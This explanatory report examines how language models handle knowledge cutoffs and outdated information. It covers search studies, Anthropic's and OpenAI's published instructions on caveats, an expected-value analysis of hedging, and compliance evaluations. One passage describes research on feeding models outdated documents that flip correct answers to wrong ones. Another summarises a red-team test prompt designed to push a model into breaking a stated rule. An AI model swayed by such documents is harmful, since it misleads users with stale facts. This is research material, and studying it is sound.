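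Some time-sensitive questions have no answer to find. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable, including questions such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" Across the whole set, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

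The harm is less clear for questions about the future and other unknowns. With search, correct abstention fell from 65.0% to 60.4% on average, but one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for the entire drop. The other eight models averaged 63.1% without search and 63.5% with it. Search also roughly doubled the average resources used per correct response in this category, which includes matching answerable questions, on a measure that combines the text processed with the number of searches. A model should therefore check whether an event has happened yet, which requires knowing today's date, before it searches for the result.

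### Why a searched answer still needs a date

A page found by search may be older than the model's own knowledge, so the model should consider the time between the source's date and the question's date. If the search for the football coach finds only the January 2023 article, the chance that Novak still has the job in October 2026 is about 15%, the same as before the search. If it finds an article from August 2026, the chance is about 92%.

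Zhang and Choi tried this calculation with DPR and two copies of Wikipedia. They treated answers from the 2018 copy as three years old and answers from the 2021 copy as current, adjusted the confidence in each, and chose the answer with the higher result. The system used the newer copy for 45.0% of the questions. It answered 19.3% of the questions correctly, which was one question fewer than when it always used the newer copy. The method might be more useful on the open web, where an older page is sometimes more relevant, but this test had only two source dates.

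Models can also abandon a correct answer when they read an outdated page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice, a law, a software instruction or a platform's rules had changed. They took the questions a model answered correctly on its own and gave it a document supporting the old answer. Without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. Instructing the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%.

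Giving the model the dates did little to prevent this. In a test of 50 changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same dated document and asked about a time before or after its advice had lapsed, but the models' answers changed only slightly between the two. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. Besides a page's publication date, the model also needs information about whether the page's content still holds.

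For the German tenant, a 2023 guide that lists a signed letter as a requirement was accurate when written, and its date alone doesn't show that the rule has since changed. A good answer would cite the current statute and say when the new rule took effect. If the model can find only the guide, it should give the guide's date and say it could not confirm the current rule.

A similar approach works for the football coach:

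| What the search finds | A suitable answer |
|---|---|
| The club's staff page, with an update date of 5 October 2026 | Novak coaches the club, according to its staff page, updated on 5 October 2026. |
| Only an article from January 2023 | The latest source I found, from January 2023, names Novak. He may have left since. |
| Only an undated page | An undated page names Novak, but I could not confirm that he is still the coach. |
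| Nothing, or search is unavailable | From memory, Novak coached the club in the early 2020s. I could not check whether he still does. |

None of these answers should be labeled with the date of the search. "As of October 2026, Novak coaches the club" would be as misleading as a cutoff label if the evidence came from 2023. An update date can also mislead, since a website may display a new date after a banner change even though nobody has checked the staff list.

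Search results also age during a conversation. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents fetch information again after a delay. The researchers wrote conversations for 76 situations, from stock trading to archival records, and varied the time before the user's last question. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the cases where the judges clearly preferred either a new lookup or a direct answer.

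The score averages how often the agent looked something up when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not, so guessing scores 50%. The models did about as well as guessing without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. People's preferences don't show whether the information had changed, but the result suggests that agents make poor use of elapsed time even when they can see it. An agent that reuses a share price from an hour ago should at least give the time of the quote.

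## What do developers tell models and users about the cutoff?

Anthropic gives Claude a cutoff date and tells it when to mention that date. OpenAI gives its models a broader rule about expressing uncertainty, and lists outdated information as one of several causes of uncertainty. Both companies prefer that a model search rather than add a caveat, and both have tried to reduce long or needless caveats. These rules describe what the developers want, not how often models do it. OpenAI has measured how often its models follow its rules overall, but its report has no separate result for outdated information.

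### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps. According to software developer Simon Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), the archive goes back to Claude 3 in July 2024. In the prompt for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic gave August 2023 as the date of the model's last update and told Claude to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date.

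Two years later, the main idea was the same. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German documentation page with the prompt in English, gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable cutoff, "past which it can't answer reliably". Anthropic tells Claude to:

- answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from today;
- give its latest information about current news and officeholders, add that it may be outdated, and point to web search;
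- neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check;
- say so when it states a name, figure or other fact that it can't verify;
- mention the cutoff only when it is relevant.

The app fills in today's date and time, so the model has both dates it needs to calculate how long ago its cutoff was. The placeholder for the date and time appears only once, near the end of the prompt. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that this position suits caching. A provider can process a prompt once and reuse the result in many chats, but only up to the first part that differs.

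Telling a model to answer as an imaginary informed person is a short way to ask for several judgments. Such a person, speaking to someone four months in the future, would expect a scheduled election to have taken place, know that a football coach might have left, and have no doubt about who wrote *Hamlet*. A model that played this role well would give caveats only where they were needed.

But the role assumes knowledge that the model may not have. A well-informed football fan in June 2026 would know who coached the club that month. If the model's last article about the club is from January 2023, an instruction to speak as that fan may encourage it to present Novak as the current coach. Anthropic asks Claude to warn that its information may be outdated, but doesn't ask it to say how old it is.

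Anthropic's rule about claims that Claude can't check addresses a different problem. ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro because the news conflicted with what it had learned. A model following the rule would reply that the event may have happened after its cutoff and suggest a search. But it would give much the same reply to someone repeating a false rumor about last week.

Some of the instructions are hard to reconcile. Claude should mention its cutoff only when relevant, but also warn the user wherever its knowledge "could be superseded". Taken literally, the second instruction covers every time-sensitive question, including how many species of elephant there are. The instruction to flag facts it can't verify is even broader, because Claude can't verify anything it remembers when search is off.

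Anthropic limits the length of these warnings: "Disclaimers and caveats are brief, with most of the response on the main answer." A short caveat takes less time to read, but this rule doesn't reduce the number of caveats.

Anthropic has not kept the rule on length in every prompt. It put a similar one in the prompt for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and Willison lists the rule among the differences between Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic also removed a ban on words such as "honestly" from the Opus 4.7 prompt and restored it in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Willison presumes that Anthropic dropped the ban because Opus 4.7 no longer overused those words. If he is right, a prompt partly corrects one model's habits, and a missing rule may mean only that the model already behaves as Anthropic wants.

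### From announcing the cutoff to searching

The Fable 5.1 prompt mentions search repeatedly, but mostly as something for the user to turn on. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this is because, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on, so most of its instructions on when Claude should search aren't public.

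Willison quotes a new passage in the prompt for Opus 4.7 that tells Claude to use a tool, such as search, to find missing information before asking the user for it. Anthropic preferred this to "asking the person to do the lookup themselves." Another passage tells Claude to check for additional tools before concluding that it can't access some kind of data. Both passages discourage Claude from replying that it lacks current information when it could look it up.

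Anthropic's prompts don't apply to its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Those companies have to supply today's date and any rules about caveats themselves. The same model may therefore add a caveat to an outdated answer in Anthropic's app but not in a travel agency's chatbot.

### Reliable knowledge and training data

Anthropic's documentation gives two cutoffs for each model. The training data cutoff is the latest date the training data cover. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which Anthropic expects the model to know events well. The reliable knowledge cutoff should usually be earlier, because training data tend to contain little about the last few months they cover.

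The two dates have different uses. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2025, but its knowledge is reliable only to June 2025. In October 2026, someone asks who holds a post that people keep for 4 years on average. Counting from the reliable date gives a gap of 16 months and a 72% chance that the model's answer still holds. Counting from the end of the training data gives 10 months and 81%. The reliable date is safer for deciding whether to add a caveat, but a researcher who needs events the model can't have seen has to use the later date, preferably with a margin.

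Willison reports that both dates for Fable 5.1 are June 2026, which is a little surprising. Dates given only to the month can hide a difference of a few weeks, and Anthropic may have found a way to cover recent events better. The reliable date could also be too optimistic. Testing the model on dated facts would show which explanation is right. Such tests have shown that some older models had effective cutoffs earlier than their stated ones.

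Fable 5.1's prompt is dated two months after the model's cutoff, so few answers were out of date at first. For the same 4-year post, the chance that its holder had not changed since the cutoff was about 96% on 1 September 2026 and will be about 75% a year later. Anthropic's wording can stay the same, but a model that follows it sensibly should give more warnings as time passes.

A conversation can also contain more than one cutoff. Users of the Claude app can switch models partway through, so Anthropic tells Claude that earlier messages giving a different cutoff may be accurate. Without this note, a model might wrongly correct a date that was accurate for the model that wrote it.

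### Adding single facts to the prompt

Developers can correct an outdated answer by writing the new fact into the system prompt. The prompt for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because its cutoff left it unsure about recent events and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, which has a reliable cutoff of January 2026.

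One sentence from the developer fixed a common and embarrassing error in every new chat, without retraining. It also gave the model a current answer, so no caveat was needed. This works best for a fact that many people ask about and that has one short answer.

The Fable 5.1 prompt still contains a correction of this kind. Anthropic tells Claude to direct people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA, which permanently closed its helpline in 2023. That was three years before the model's cutoff, so the training data probably include reports of the closure, along with many older pages that recommend the line. A later cutoff doesn't reliably solve this problem, because models often give an older answer even when they have also learned the newer one. The correction is worth an extra sentence in the prompt because a person in distress may not try a second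 number.

Facts in a prompt can go out of date too. Anthropic allows Claude to reproduce song lyrics and poems "first published before 1929". That was the public domain limit in the United States in 2024, but the limit moves forward a year each January and had reached 1931 by 2026. Anthropic may have chosen the earlier year as a safety margin. If it didn't, the year in its instructions is outdated, though this only makes Claude too cautious.

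Adding facts by hand doesn't scale. If 10,000 public posts change hands every 4 years on average, about seven change each day. Someone would have to notice each change, write a line about it and delete the line when the next person took over. The model would also have to process the whole list in every chat, although most users would need none of it. A search can find just the fact a user asks about.

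Extra text can also affect unrelated answers. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample reply about a skateboarding axolotl, and Willison wonders whether it will make the model slightly more likely to think of axolotls. A long list of recent political changes could similarly lead the model to bring them up where they don't belong. Anthropic is more cautious with the product information in the prompt, where it lists its current models, tells Claude that the details may have changed, and gives it a web page to recommend for anything else.

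### OpenAI's rule on uncertainty

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version in 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviors. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should also consider how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause.

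OpenAI names the knowledge cutoff and rapidly changing circumstances as causes of outdated information. Both factors also appear in the rule for weighing a caveat's benefits against its drawbacks.

The rule is a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Model Spec, so context can override it without an explicit instruction. For example, if a company's software accepts only a name in a fixed format, a model could reasonably leave out the warning that the name may be outdated. A separate rule about factual errors has more authority, and only an explicit instruction can override it. A model that lacks confidence in an answer should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. It should leave out uncertain details that aren't essential.

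OpenAI illustrates these rules with sample responses. Several bear on dates or excessive hedging:

| Question | What OpenAI accepts | What OpenAI criticizes |
|---|---|---|
| What is the population of Paraguay? | A web search, then "approximately 6,972,807" as of 8 January 2025 | 6,109,644, described as the current figure and credited to the 2022 census |
| Who is on the Giants' roster? | The San Francisco team's players "as of August 2023", if the model knows that the user is a fan | The same kind of list when the user could mean another team |
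| Why does Acme want to buy XYZ? | Reported and possible reasons, with a note that neither company has confirmed them | A flat assertion, or a reply that it is hard to say and all speculation |
| What is the MD5 hash of "hello"? (a fixed code computed from the word) | The correct code, stated plainly | A wrong code. Adding "If I remember correctly" to the right one is a minor fault |

The Paraguay example shows OpenAI's preference for searching, but it is a poor example of outdated knowledge. The rejected figure is a census count, and the accepted one, which is 14% higher, is an estimate that the website Worldometer based on United Nations data. If both were accurate, the population would have grown by at least 4.5% a year since the census, which is far too fast to be plausible. Most of the difference must come from the sources' different methods.

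The word "currently" is a fault in the rejected answer. But the accepted answer gives a population estimate to the last person, although OpenAI tells models elsewhere in the same section to use round numbers for uncertain quantities. Readers also can't tell much from its date about how old the underlying data is. A better answer would give a population of about 6.1 million from the 2022 census and about 7 million from a UN-based estimate for January 2025, and mention that the sources disagree.

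The roster example seems to require less of the model. A baseball team's roster can change several times in a month, yet OpenAI accepts a list that was more than two years old when it published this edition. The example is about resolving an ambiguous question, so OpenAI may not have noticed how old the list was. But a model trained on both examples could learn to look up a slow-changing population and recite a fast-changing roster from memory.

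OpenAI also discourages models from giving percentages or confidence intervals unless someone asks. It suggests everyday phrases such as "I think" and the blanket caveat "If my information is up to date".

### What the ranking of answers leaves open

OpenAI ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging makes a right answer less valuable. But the ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

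Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.9, 0, −0.5 and −1 points, and *q* is the chance that the answer is right. The expected scores are

plain answer: *q* − (1 − *q*)

hedged answer: 0.9*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*)

no answer: 0.

A hedged answer then scores best when *q* is between 36% and 83%. A plain answer scores best above that range, and no answer scores best below it. The model should therefore state a mountain's height plainly after 18 months (98.5%) and hedge when naming the holder of a 4-year post (69%). It should not name Novak as the current coach based on an article from January 2023 (15%).

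Higher stakes change the result but not the order. Suppose a confident wrong answer to the German tenant loses 100 points and a hedged wrong answer loses 50. Even with a 97% chance of being right, a hedged answer has an expected score of −0.63, so giving no answer is better. Searching is best, because reading the current statute can raise the chance of being right.

Like simpler grading schemes, the ranking has no clear place for dated claims. If Novak has since left, "As of January 2023, Novak coached the club" could count as either a hedged wrong answer, which ranks below giving no answer, or a useful partial answer.

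### Changes during 2026

OpenAI has also tried to reduce caveats by changing its models. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 as reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. The notes give no figures, so it is unclear how many of the removed caveats were about dates or whether any were useful.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Knowledge of recent events is one such limit for a model without search. OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters because a model without search can mistake a question about recent news for one with a false premise.

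In another revision on 29 October, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and don't know. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of its detailed advice on style, arguing that the form of a response should depend on the user's preferences. A user who dislikes caveats might then see fewer of them, even when the model's information is old.

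The new examples may not help much with hard cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the document similar in practice to the old one but complains that many of the added examples have obvious answers. The Paraguay example is easy when the model has a working search tool. It is harder to decide how to answer when the model can't search, the name it remembers is probably still right, and a mistake would do moderate harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave most of that decision to the model.

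### What users and the public can find out

People who use a chatbot rarely see these documents. Anthropic gives the cutoff in its documentation and in a system prompt that the app doesn't show, so users learn the date only if Claude mentions it or they look it up. The date a model gives can also differ from the documented one. Users reported that GPT-5.4 gave a cutoff 14 months earlier than the one in OpenAI's documentation.

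Publishing old prompts lets outsiders follow the changes. Willison has turned Anthropic's archive into a public version history where anyone can compare two prompts line by line. He also uses a language model to summarize the changes, but its instructions treat a new cutoff date as a routine change to leave out, so anyone tracking cutoffs has to read the full comparison.

Laws in the EU and California also call for some information about dates. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for it, from July 2025, asks for the month and year in which developers last collected data and the period in which their crawlers gathered text from the web. California's AB 2013, which became law in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the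 period in which they collected the data and a notice if collection is ongoing.

These dates can help outsiders check a stated training data cutoff. They are less useful for judging an answer, because a recent collection can contain pages that are many years old. Neither the template nor the California law requires developers to test when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable or to tell people the cutoff while they use a chatbot.

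### Do models follow the guidance?

OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often the models do. OpenAI's researchers divided the document into 225 specific requirements and, with help from models such as GPT-5, wrote 596 short test conversations, each with a note explaining what would count as meeting the requirement.

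GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a response as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better than GPT-4o, though some improvement was expected. OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models, so the test partly measured them against rules written later. The small drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking could be chance, since each score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

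The overall score is very weak evidence of how a model handles outdated knowledge. The 596 conversations cover 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three each, so a model could fail every test about old information and still score above 95%. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the tests by importance or by how often each situation occurs. They also still want to cover tool use, which OpenAI's preferred response to the Paraguay question depends on.

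Using GPT-5 as the grader is a particular problem for time-sensitive questions because its stated cutoff is September 2024. If an officeholder has changed since then, GPT-5 could approve a confident but outdated answer unless the note for that test contains the current one. It could also mark down a correct answer about an event after its cutoff. People checked the notes, but a note that names the current officeholder needs checking again after every change.

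Researchers outside the company can also write tests from the same document. *SpecEval* (2025) gives an example based on the April 2025 edition, in which OpenAI asked models to be "rationally optimistic". The test prompt requests a comment promising a failing student success as long as they stay hopeful, without mentioning any practical steps. The sample response complies, assuring the student that success is bound to come. The prompt is useful because it pushes the model to break the rule, whereas Guo and Wolfe focused on simple everyday situations.

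The same approach would work for caveats about dates. A tester could ask for a current minister's name and specify a single name with no disclaimers. Under OpenAI's rules, a model with search should look the name up. If the model has no search, its answer would show whether it lets the user's request override the guideline on uncertainty.

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence on current products is mostly individual failures and studies of related behavior. Claude named an old iPhone in September 2026 with search on, although Anthropic had been telling its models since at least April to use their tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched far more often than GPT-5.3-chat on the same requests, although both developers prefer that their models search.
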